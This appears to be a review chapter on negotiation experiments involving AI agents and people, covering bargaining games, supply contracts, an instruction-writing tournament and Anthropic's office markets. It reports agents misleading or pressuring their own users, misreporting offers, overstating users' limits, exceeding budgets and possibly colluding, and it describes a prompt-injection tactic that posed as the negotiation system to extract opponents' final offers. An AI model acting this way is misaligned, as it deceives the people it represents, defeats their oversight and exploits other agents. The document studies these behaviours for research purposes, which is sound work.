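*Choose Your Agent* used Gemini 2.5 Flash again, this time with instructions developed to make it trade well. Groups of these agents achieved 59.5% of the possible surplus, compared with 53.7% for human groups in the earlier study (both ±2.4 points). The same model can apparently trade poorly or fairly well depending on its instructions.

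The 243 people in this study also played in groups of three. In one of their games, they could hand any decision to the agent, and nobody could see whether an offer came from a person or an agent. These groups achieved about 62% of the possible surplus. This was more than the earlier human groups achieved, but the difference could be due to chance after accounting for the researchers having tested three kinds of AI assistance. The study found no sign that combining people and agents made trade harder.

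The players used the agent for about half of their offers but only a quarter of their replies, so people judged most of the agents' offers themselves. The published counts imply that the groups accepted roughly 45% of the agents' offers and 50% of those that people made by hand. The comparison is rough because people chose when to use the agent and may have done so on difficult turns. But it gives no reason to think people are especially likely to accept an AI's offers when they don't know their source.

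### Negotiating a supply contract

A second kind of experiment uses a more realistic negotiation, in which a supplier and a retailer have to agree on a wholesale price and an order quantity without knowing how many customers there will be. In 2021, Davis and Hyndman published results from people playing this game. In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had language models take both roles and compared the outcomes with the human ones.

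The models generally bargained like people, using simple rules of thumb, but were more inclined to agree. As a result, the supplier and retailer together earned more of the available profit, though they may have divided it less equally.

The bicycle sale shows how a readiness to agree can have both effects. Suppose ten sellers will each accept no less than $40, and ten buyers will each pay no more than $60. Eight pairs settle on $50, but the last two buyers refuse to go above $42. If the last two sellers are offended and walk away, the ten pairs capture $160 of the possible $200 surplus, and every deal is even. If those sellers take any price above $40, the pairs capture the full $200, but two sellers each get only $2 of a $20 surplus. They are still better off than with no sale, but a buyer who learns that sellers will accept $42 has no reason to offer the next one $50.

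Kirshner and colleagues also found that deceiving the agents into believing that costs were higher than they were could help the supplier, at the expense of the retailer and the total profit. A firm might therefore offset its agent's readiness to concede by giving it a false limit, just as the bicycle's owner might tell her agent that she needs at least $50. But the agent would then refuse a buyer who could pay only $45.

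The human results came from an earlier study by Davis and Hyndman, so negotiations were not randomly assigned to people or models. The models had an advantage over people who, according to Liang and Xu, already reached agreement at high rates and with little delay, even when one side had private information.

### Measuring models against theory

Liang and Xu studied a similar supply contract, in which only the buyer knew the state of demand. They compared their models with a theoretical equilibrium rather than with people. In this equilibrium, the seller revises its beliefs about demand after seeing what the buyer offers or refuses. For instance, a buyer facing low demand has to make an offer that a buyer facing high demand would not want to copy, because otherwise the seller has no reason to believe that demand is low. The models received the payoff formulas and the odds of high or low demand,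 but no advice on what to offer or how to interpret the other side's offers.

The models agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and, before losses from delay, captured 95.4% of the maximum possible surplus. They took more rounds than the equilibrium requires, so they were not simply accepting the first offer, and the strongest models never accepted a loss-making contract. Recent models therefore seem able to agree at a high rate without the indiscriminate concessions that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made in the chip game.

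The models still differed in how much they gave away, and more capable models did not always give away less. When the strongest models of different companies negotiated with each other, Google's kept 48% of the surplus as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27%. Qwen sellers kept a similar share, 30% on average, when Qwen models negotiated with copies of themselves, so they seem to concede whether the buyer is a copy or another company's model.

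People, like models, may take longer to agree or gain less surplus than the equilibrium predicts, so comparing models with theory can't show whether models reach agreement more easily than people do.

### When people write the instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether agents that run on the same model settle on similar terms when they negotiate the sale of a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal would create a surplus of $4,000. Each participant wrote instructions for a buying agent and a selling agent, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The agents then negotiated with those of other participants. The researchers paid participants according to the average surplus that their two agents won, so everyone had the same goal. For comparison,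 other pairs of people negotiated the same sale themselves.

The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the people who negotiated in person, and perhaps slightly more. When the researchers matched agents with different partners, the results depended systematically on who had written the instructions, so randomness in the model's responses did not account for all the variation. The writers' personality, gender and other characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. Numerical summaries of the instructions' text explained 63%. Using better models made little difference.

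This study measures how much outcomes vary, not how often negotiators agree, and prices could vary widely even if every negotiation ended in a deal. But the result weakens one reason for expecting AI agents to agree easily, which is that copies of a model reason similarly. If one author tells a selling agent to accept no less than $21,000 and another tells a buying agent to pay no more than $19,000, agents that follow these instructions will not reach a deal, even though they share a model and both authors would profit from a sale at $20,000.

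### Why models concede

Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, suggest that their models treated any agreement as better than none. That is the right way to judge a final offer, but it is a mistake early on, when there is still time to bargain. A bicycle seller who will take no less than $40 gains only $1 by accepting an opening offer of $41, when another round or two might have raised the price to $50.

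They think this attitude may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so a model may learn to be agreeable in conversation and then behave the same way in a negotiation. Qian and colleagues give a similar explanation for the offers in the chip game. They add that the models may have played cautiously because they received no feedback on their results during the game, or may have learned to avoid unequal outcomes by being generous. They regard the cause as unknown, and neither study tested these explanations by changing how the models were trained.

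Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, varied the training of models that negotiate a sale. In one stage, the models learned to imitate examples of bargaining, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. In another, they learned through trial and error with rewards for their results, which raised the deal rate again but lost them some of the surplus they had gained. The researchers attribute this trade-off to what the training rewarded, so developers can apparently make a model more or less ready to agree. Even so, most recent models usually reach a deal, as they did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, though how much they concede varies.

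### A habit of conceding or a special fit

If two language models agree easily, it may be because they suit each other especially well or because each is easy for anyone to bargain with. These experiments can't show which, because they had no groups that mixed people and models.

There is a hint in the chip game results that generous offers alone might be enough to bring about agreement. In the three-colour version, the offers that GPT-4o groups refused gave 0.92 chips for each chip requested, which is between the averages for offers that human groups accepted (1.04) and refused (0.84). By these figures, GPT-4o was not obviously easier to satisfy than a person. Its groups stood out because the players offered so much, and people might well have accepted the same offers. The evidence is weak because the number of chips doesn't show what a trade was worth to the player responding, and GPT-4o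 players may have had different reasons for refusing.

The Qwen sellers also seem to have conceded more out of habit than from any special understanding of their own kind, since they kept about as little against other companies' models as against copies of themselves. But all their partners were AIs. A person might have accepted the same terms at once, or noticed that the seller was conceding and held out for more.

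Qian and colleagues raise this possibility about people in general. People in their human groups traded fairly with strangers they would never meet, perhaps because they assumed the strangers also cared about fairness. People who know they face a machine may not assume this, and people who discover it usually concedes may demand more from it. Mixed groups could then reach fewer agreements than all-AI groups even if the models conceded just as much to people as to each other.

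## What happens when a person bargains with a machine

A person and an AI agent may fail to agree because the person treats the agent worse than they would treat a human who behaved the same way. They may also fail because the agent misjudges people, for instance by making offers that they find insulting. A better-designed agent could avoid insulting people, but they might still treat it worse because it is a machine.

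In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) changed both things at once by replacing human opponents with an AI in a laboratory at the University of Osaka. Their game was simple enough to compare what people did with what theory predicts.

### The game and its solution

Two players divide 100 points in at most three stages:

1. The first player proposes a split, which the second player accepts or refuses.
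2. If the second player refuses, he makes a counteroffer.
3. If the first player refuses that, she makes a final offer. If the second player refuses it, both get nothing.

Both players lose points by delaying, because each new stage multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. An even split is worth 50 points to each player at the first stage, 30 and 20 at the second, and 18 and 8 at the third.

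Backward induction is a way to work out what two rational players would do if each cared only about their own points. It starts from the last stage:

- **Stage 3.** The second player gets nothing by refusing, so he accepts even an offer of zero. The first player keeps all 100 points, which are worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36.
- **Stage 2.** The first player can get 36 by waiting, so she refuses anything worth less. A share of 60 is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36. The second player therefore offers 60 and keeps 40, which is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.
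- **Stage 1.** The second player can get 16 by refusing, so the first player offers him 16 and keeps 84. He accepts.

The theory predicts that the players will immediately agree to an 84 to 16 split. The first player gets the larger share because she makes both the first and the last offer and loses less by waiting.

### People against GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues recruited 78 participants, mostly students, and put 26 in each of three conditions. Everyone played ten rounds, with a random role each time. In the first condition, people played each other. In the second, they played OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive its points.

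The third condition also used GPT-5.4, but its earnings could go to a person. Each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI in the same role had earned against someone else. Participants learned from the instructions that their pay might depend on an AI's earnings, but had to infer that their own opponent's earnings might go to another participant.

| | Two people | Person and AI | Person and AI whose earnings may go to a person |
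|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers that people accepted | 88.5% | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| Opening offers that the AI accepted | – | 84.6% | 83.8% |
| Games settled at the first stage | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Games without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Share of the 100 points that the players kept | 89% | 90–92% | 94–96% |

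The ranges in the last row follow from the number of deals at each stage. A second-stage deal is worth 40 to 60 points in total, depending on the split, and a third-stage deal is worth 16 to 36.

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered other people, and they were no more generous when another person might receive the AI's earnings. But they were no more likely to refuse low offers from the AI. They accepted 85% of opening offers below 50 from humans and 86% from the AI. The rate was 98% when refusing might cost another person money. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position tempts people to ask for a lot regardless of who benefits on the other side, while a responder has to decide directly whether to destroy someone's earnings.

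Replacing a person with a machine therefore changed the split without making agreement slower. It may also have prevented some impasses, since 11 of 130 games between people ended without a deal, compared with 5 of 260 between a person and the AI. These numbers are small, and a few stubborn participants could account for the 11, but the counteroffers also suggest an effect. People who refused another person's opening offer then offered that person only 27 points on average, and only one of those 15 games ended in a deal at the second stage. GPT-5.4's counteroffers averaged 58 points, close to the theoretically optimal 60.

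GPT-5.4's opening offers also seem to have been reasonably well suited to what people would accept. It offered 40 points in 253 of 260 games, far above the theoretical 16 and close to what people offered each other. A second player can't gain by refusing 40, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 at the next stage. Yet people in the second condition refused 18 of its 130 opening offers, and each time they asked for a split worth less to them than the offer they had refused.

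GPT-5.4 also refused offers when doing so left it worse off, which is usually seen as a human reaction to unfairness. In the second condition, it refused 20 opening offers, each time making a counteroffer that was worth less to it. In the third condition, people refused only 3 opening offers and GPT-5.4 refused 21, so GPT-5.4 caused most of the remaining delay. The experiment had no games between two AIs, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.4 would have refused another AI's offers as often.

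### Treating machines worse than people

Well before language models could bargain, researchers found that people take advantage of machines. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played simple games with a human or an AI. The participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human but cooperated with it less. They felt guilty about exploiting humans, but not about exploiting the AI.

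The Trust game shows why distrust can't be the whole explanation. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for himself with nothing for the first player. By then he knows the first player has trusted him, so sharing doesn't expose him to being exploited. Among participants in the United States, 75% of second players shared with a human and 34% shared with an AI. First players trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a human (78% and 74%).

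The machine's behaviour can't explain this gap either, because the "AI" was a simple program that cooperated as often as the human players had and differed from them only in how it was described.

The gap depends on where people live. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the same games. There, 66% of second players shared with a human and 56% with an AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% of Japanese participants cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI, compared with 49% and 36% in the United States. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans who had done the same.

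The participants in Osaka nevertheless offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered people. That may be because they had to divide a fixed sum and Fu and colleagues told them that nobody would receive the AI's points, so they would lose any point they gave the AI without benefiting anyone. How much Japanese participants share with a machine may therefore depend on the game.

Godazgar and colleagues isolated the effect of the label more strictly by using only human players in their three-person game. A player who faced one opponent labelled "Human" and one labelled "AI" typically offered the "Human" about 3.3 of the 12 points and the "AI" about 2.5. Players labelled "AI" were also included in somewhat fewer final agreements (83.5%, compared with 88.2% for the others), but 71% of the gap in earnings came from less favourable terms in the deals they did join. The gap narrowed little over ten rounds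 with the same partners.

Labelling players as AI mostly moved money from one player to another. Players earned an average of £0.768 per round in groups where everyone appeared as an AI, only 5% less than in groups where everyone appeared as human (£0.805). If people's attitudes toward AI seriously obstructed agreement, the all-"AI" groups should have earned much less, because each member believed both of the others were machines.

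Other recent experiments have found similar attitudes towards language models, but people were not always hostile to them. A survey of this work by Fu and colleagues cites a 2025 study by Dvorak and co-authors in which people offered less when a language model decided for the other side. In another 2025 study, by Borthakur and co-authors, people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than the same ones from a human, but refused favourable offers less often.

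### What the machine does

An algorithm can cooperate well with copies of itself and still do badly with people who don't know it is a machine. Crandall and colleagues found this before they built S#, when they compared 25 existing algorithms. The best of these, S++, quickly learned to cooperate with itself. But when it played four repeated games with people, S++ and its human partner both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other in these games either.

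S# is S++ with the ability to send and understand simple messages. It tells its partner what it plans to do, and it uses the partner's proposals to choose its own strategy. In the final experiment, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#. Many of them couldn't tell which partners were human. The results for the three pairings were roughly as follows:

| Pairing | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
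|---|---|---|
| Two people | Low | About twice as high |
| Person and S# | Low | About twice as high |
| Two copies of S# | As high as the other pairings with messages | Highest |

Suppose that without messages, human pairs and mixed pairs both cooperated at a rate of x. Two machines then cooperated at about 2x, so AA + HH – 2 × HA is about 2x + x – 2x = x. The rate barely changed when the algorithm replaced one of the two people, but roughly doubled when it replaced both. This is the clearest sign so far of an advantage that appears only between two machines.

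A likely reason for the gap is that people are less reliable, since one player who keeps breaking a pattern of cooperation can spoil it for a loyal partner. It may also have helped that a copy of S++ responds to moves in ways that S++ can learn quickly. Prejudice can't explain the gap, because the interface hid whether each player was a person or a machine. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study of the same algorithm, also found that S++ was much worse at cooperating with people than with copies of itself when it couldn't send messages.

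Language models have removed this particular obstacle, since they can explain themselves in ordinary words. How they behave still matters a great deal. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 people took part in an experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each met a new partner in every one of ten rounds and exchanged messages before choosing. Some played other people. The rest played language-model agents and knew that they were machines. The researchers gave the agents one of three characters:

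- Selfish agents cared only about their own payoff.
- Cooperative agents tried to help their partner.
- Fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest, with a slight preference for their own.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with both the selfish agents and the cooperative ones, even though the cooperative agents almost always cooperated. Some people evidently take advantage of an agent that always gives way, and they might have done the same with the conceding models in the chip game.

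All of these agents had the same label, so the differences between them came from what they said and did. The main results also held when the researchers didn't tell people what kind of partner they had.

However, the fair agents may have compensated for people's attitudes without changing them. Participants rated these agents as more trustworthy than human partners and more often agreed to cooperate with them, but they also broke those agreements more often than they did with people. If participants had treated machines and humans alike, they would probably have cooperated more with the fair agents than with people, instead of equally.

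Generosity does not always leave a machine worse off. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes an experiment in which people played repeatedly with a single programmed partner, which the researchers presented as either a bot or a human. With the label held constant, the odds that a participant would cooperate were 2.3 times as high with a partner that always cooperated as with one that chose at random, and 2.5 times as high with one that played tit-for-tat. People may have more reason to cooperate when they keep the same partner than when they meet a new one every round.

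Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated supply contracts with language-model suppliers. The outcomes mostly resembled those between people, but the models got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Language models tend to concede to each other, but this result suggests that their readiness to agree does not always leave a human partner better off.

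### People who bargain with an AI's help

A person and an AI can also disagree while they are on the same side. In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 participants played three rounds of the chip-trading game, each with a different kind of optional help from the same model. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate, if used, made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it.

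| Help available | Share of the possible surplus | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| None (groups from an earlier study) | 54% | 21% |
| Adviser | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62% | 19% |

The researchers attribute the adviser's and coach's poor results to what they call a human filter. Trades that people proposed on their own involved about 10 chips, while those the AI helped with involved 12 or 13. Players changed 29% of the adviser's proposals, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only 31% revised an offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept another player's offer, players kept their first decision 96% of the time.

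The figures support this explanation only in part. In the adviser's games, accepted trades that began with the AI created about 20% more surplus than those that people made alone. But these AI-started trades created almost as much surplus as the delegate's trades, and there were about as many of them. Most of the difference between the two kinds of game came from trades that people proposed without help, which were much better when a delegate was available. The researchers think the delegate's offers improved everybody's trading, but they acknowledge that skilled players may have been more likely to trade without the delegate. The delegate's overall benefit may also be due to chance.

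Time pressure may also have contributed. The model took more than 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond. Players with an adviser or a coach had to read the response and act on it in the time left, while the delegate needed no further attention.

The players' preferences were much clearer than the effects on surplus. More than twice as many players wanted the adviser as wanted the delegate, and those who chose the adviser often mentioned keeping control. The researchers deliberately did not tell players how well the model played, so some might have chosen differently had they known. If firms and consumers share this preference, many negotiations that look like one AI bargaining with another will still have a person on each side who can change the offers.

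## Tournaments and markets with AI agents on both sides

Researchers have also studied negotiations in which people write the instructions and AI agents do everything else. These studies can show how much agreement between agents depends on the models and their instructions, and whether the deals are good for the people the agents represent. Without human negotiators, though, they can't show whether agents agree more easily with each other than with humans. If agents almost always reach a deal under some instructions and often fail under others, the deal rate from one set of instructions doesn't describe bargaining between AIs in general, and comparing it with a human rate could mislead.

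### A tournament of written instructions

In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their colleagues ran an online competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times, according to the announcement of the results' publication in the journal PNAS (GlobeNewswire, 2026). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft, describes the method and covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations.

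All the agents ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and differed only in the instructions entrants had written. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp and on a rental contract, and could rewrite their instructions after seeing the results. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair negotiation was only about price, while the rental contract and the job offer had several terms, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. The researchers scored each agent on its own gain, the total gain, the number of turns it took and the impression it left on the other agent.

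They also had another model rate how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on winning). Warmer agents reached deals more often, whether they negotiated only a price or several terms. They gained less from each deal than colder agents, but in the negotiations with several terms their extra deals more than made up for this. Dominant agents gained more from the deals they reached, but the total gain was smaller.

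Suppose a warm agent earns 50 points per deal and reaches a deal 80% of the time, while a ruthless agent earns 70 points per deal but reaches one half the time. If an impasse earns nothing, the warm agent averages 0.8 × 50 = 40 points per negotiation and the ruthless one 0.5 × 70 = 35. The average gain per deal also makes the ruthless agent look better than it is, because it leaves out every opponent who walked away and counts those most willing to give in.

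One entrant told an agent to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. GlobeNewswire reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it gained little for itself. Another entrant told an agent to build rapport like a therapist, then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. This agent did well on deals reached, its own gain and the total gain.

One possible reason that AI agents walk away from rude partners is that language models learn from text by people, who break off talks with bullies. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 also refused offers even when refusing left it worse off. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to put up with whatever the other does. Warmth was also not assigned at random, so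 entrants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects.

The impasses are more direct evidence of whether AIs reach agreement easily. An agent with one of the highest deal rates in the competition reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, so most of the others failed in at least 19% of theirs. Liang and Xu's agents agreed 98.9% of the time. Using the same model therefore did not ensure agreement when different people had written the agents' instructions. The choice of model may also have lowered the deal rate, though. When Zhu and colleagues had models haggle over real products, GPT-4o-mini closed fewer deals than average at every budget they gave the buyer.

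By the time of the draft, 259 people had also taken part in the competition, completing 1,550 negotiations with the agents. That was about six per agent, and the researchers thought a reliable ranking needed at least 100. Agents that made a good impression on other agents tended to make a good impression on people too, with a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. Warmth may therefore help with both kinds of partner, but the correlation can't show whether people reached deals with these agents as often as other agents did.

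### Tactics that work on models but not on people

The agent that gained the most for itself relied on prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in text that a model reads so that the model follows it. The agent disguised a message as coming from the system running the negotiation and used it to ask opponents for their planned offers, including their final one. Many opponents complied, and the agent then pressed for terms close to that final offer. A person would probably have recognised the request as improper.

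An agent that learned the bicycle buyer's limit was $60 would no longer risk losing the sale by asking for too much, but it could ask for $59. A trick like this could make it easier for agents to agree but make the agreement worth very little to one of the principals. Opponents also rated the agent that used the trick among the worst 4% for the impression it made, which kept it from winning overall.

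The overall winner used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It had instructions to work out its goals, the importance of each term, the worst price it would accept and what the other side probably wanted, along with safeguards to stop opponents from extracting this information. Vaccaro and colleagues ranked it above 99% of the agents for total gain and above 93% for its own gain. Textbooks have long recommended this kind of preparation to human negotiators, but an agent can repeat it before each of several hundred negotiations without getting tired.

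GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in early 2025, and newer models may resist such tricks better. The winner's safeguards show that instructions can also help. So an agent's success against unprotected opponents poorly predicts how it would do once everyone expects the trick.

### An office market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods, unlike the imaginary ones the MIT agents negotiated over. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let agents trade their belongings. Claude, the company's language model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee received $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, made offers and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting the people they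 represented.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

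It is hard to tell from these figures how easily the agents agreed. The employees listed more than 500 items, so most did not sell, but nobody knows how many of the unsold items another employee would have bought at a price the owner would accept. A failed negotiation also matters less in a market than in a two-player game, because the agent can try someone else. There was also no comparison group of employees who traded for themselves.

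Because models were assigned at random, the mixed markets do show how a weaker agent affects its user's results. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than participants with Haiku. Some of these deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users who wanted the same items, so giving everyone Opus would not necessarily add two deals per person. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was only $12. In one case, the same buyer bought a broken folding bicycle from the same seller for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

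Prices averaged $18.63 when both agents were Opus and $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer. This $5.55 gap probably overstates the buyer's disadvantage, because the two kinds of pair traded different items. In a like-for-like comparison, a weaker buyer paid $2.45 more, less than half the gap.

People who got worse deals did not seem to notice. Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets and asked about those results before revealing which models had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the survey could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus. A worse deal would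 be harder to notice in an ordinary market, where people would not see what another agent could have got for them.

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the gap. Instructions mattered much more in the MIT competition and in the car sale studied by Imas, Lee and Misra. Participants in both studies were trying to win and could test and improve their instructions. Anthropic's employees only answered questions in a short interview, and at least one cared more about seeming nice to colleagues than about the price.

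### What a weaker agent costs

Zhu and colleagues found that a weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer. They treated the model DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared seven pairings on the 39 negotiations that all seven completed. The table shows five of the pairings.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from the retail price | Average payment compared with two DeepSeek-R1 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
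| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% less |

Even the smaller percentages can be a lot of money. The products included houses, and the average payment between two strong agents was about $1.4 million, so a GPT-3.5 buyer paid almost $30,000 more. In Anthropic's office market, by contrast, buyers with a weaker model lost about as much as sellers with one.

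All of these negotiations ended in a deal, and the weaker agents may have made agreement easier by conceding more. A firm that chose its agent by deal rate alone could therefore pick the one that gets it the worst terms.

### Completed deals that fail the principal

GPT-3.5 is one such agent. As a seller in the full experiment, it closed more deals than average at every budget but earned the lowest total profit of the nine models. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much. GPT-4o-mini had the opposite problem, with the highest profit per sale but too few sales.

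In one condition, the agents should never have made a deal, because the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's wholesale cost and any price would break at least one side's limit. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time there. As a buyer, it exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time across all conditions, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

Buyers with large budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for their budget and they revealed it, although their instructions said not to do so unless necessary. Weak buyers with low budgets kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated its minimum, until the software stopped them at 30 rounds.

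Those models were mostly weak by today's standards, but even an agent that respects its principal's limits can make a poor deal when a better partner is available. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Assistant agents shopped on behalf of customers, and service agents sold for invented businesses such as Mexican restaurants. An assistant had to search for businesses, question them, compare their proposals and pay. At first it did not know which businesses could fill the order or at what price, and the businesses did not know the customer's budget.

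Agents should have an advantage over people in such a market, because asking 50 restaurants about their menus and parking would take a person hours but an agent very little effort. In practice, the best models came close to the greatest possible benefit only when search worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying quickly as from offering better quality.

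Suppose two sellers each need at least $40 for a bicycle, and a buyer would pay up to $60 for one and $80 for the other, which fits him better. If his agent takes the first offer and buys the bicycle he values at $60, the sale creates a surplus of $20. Waiting and buying the other would have created a surplus of $40. The agent closes a deal either way, so its deal rate doesn't measure the loss.

An agent may also trade skilfully and still buy the wrong thing because it knows too little about its principal. In Anthropic's market, one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

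Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a later experiment that measured how well agents knew what people wanted. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and traded with each other. Each employee also ranked ten books, as did their agent. The two rankings put a pair of books in the same order 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

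Anthropic considered this a good result for such a short conversation, and found that the agents traded well with the information they had. The market still fell short of what was possible, mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Two poorly informed agents can immediately agree on a swap that suits neither reader, a problem that a longer interview might prevent but better bargaining would not.

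The researchers then reran each trading session dozens of times with other models and instructions. As in the office market, the model made more difference to how well an agent negotiated than its instructions did. This comparison depends on which models and instructions the researchers tried, so it does not show that instructions are unimportant. The MIT entrants all used the same model, and only their instructions explained why some agents usually closed a deal while opponents walked away from others.

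Some easy deals may also result from collusion, one of the problems that Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports from experiments with groups of Claude agents.

### When the principal stays involved

In most of these studies, people gave their agents instructions and then took no further part in the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what changes when one side's principal stays involved. In 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games, each of eight models negotiated with a copy of itself. In one condition, both agents received their principals' preferences in writing and worked alone. In the other, one agent had a user whom it could consult in private and whose consent it needed before closing a deal. The user was also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

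The researchers then tested two less involved users. One answered every question with a stock reply, such as telling the agent to decide. The other discussed the task before the negotiation and gave stock replies after that.

| Outcome for the agent with a user | No user | Stock replies only | Discussion at the start only | User who takes part throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout compared with no user | – | 0.3% less | 7.0% more | 13.7% more |
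| Negotiations in which the agent misled or pressured its user | – | 8.6% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| Negotiations with misconduct towards the other side | 2.6% | about 4% | about 4% | 5.5% |

The higher payouts mostly came at the other side's expense. Payouts rose by 25.9% in a game about splitting $100, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but did not clearly change in two games where both players could gain by trading several kinds of goods. On average, agents with a user made more demanding opening offers, conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. Needing the user's consent may also have helped them hold out.

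Agents with a user also exaggerated how firm that user's position was. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed requirement in 17.4% of negotiations, compared with 2.9% when no user was present. One user described a target as something to aim for and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. This tactic had little relation to payouts. If both sides used it, they could miss good deals, as two programs do when they commit to incompatible prices.

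When agents misbehaved towards their users, they mostly misreported the negotiation. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said this. In another negotiation, the agent promised its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Pan and colleagues found that such behaviour did not raise payouts, so it looks more like a malfunction than a strategy. It could still help two agents close a deal, because a user who believes there is no better offer has a reason to consent. Requiring the user's approval therefore protects the user only if the agent reports the offers accurately.

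How often agents misled or pressured their users depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 50% of negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%, according to another language model that judged the transcripts. Agents with users also had to ask for preferences that agents without users received in writing, so the user's presence was not the only difference between the two groups. Real people might ask harder questions than the simulated users did, or might approve deals with less thought. Agents that negotiate well from written instructions may behave differently when the people they represent can talk to them.

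## Pricing algorithms that face other algorithms or human rivals

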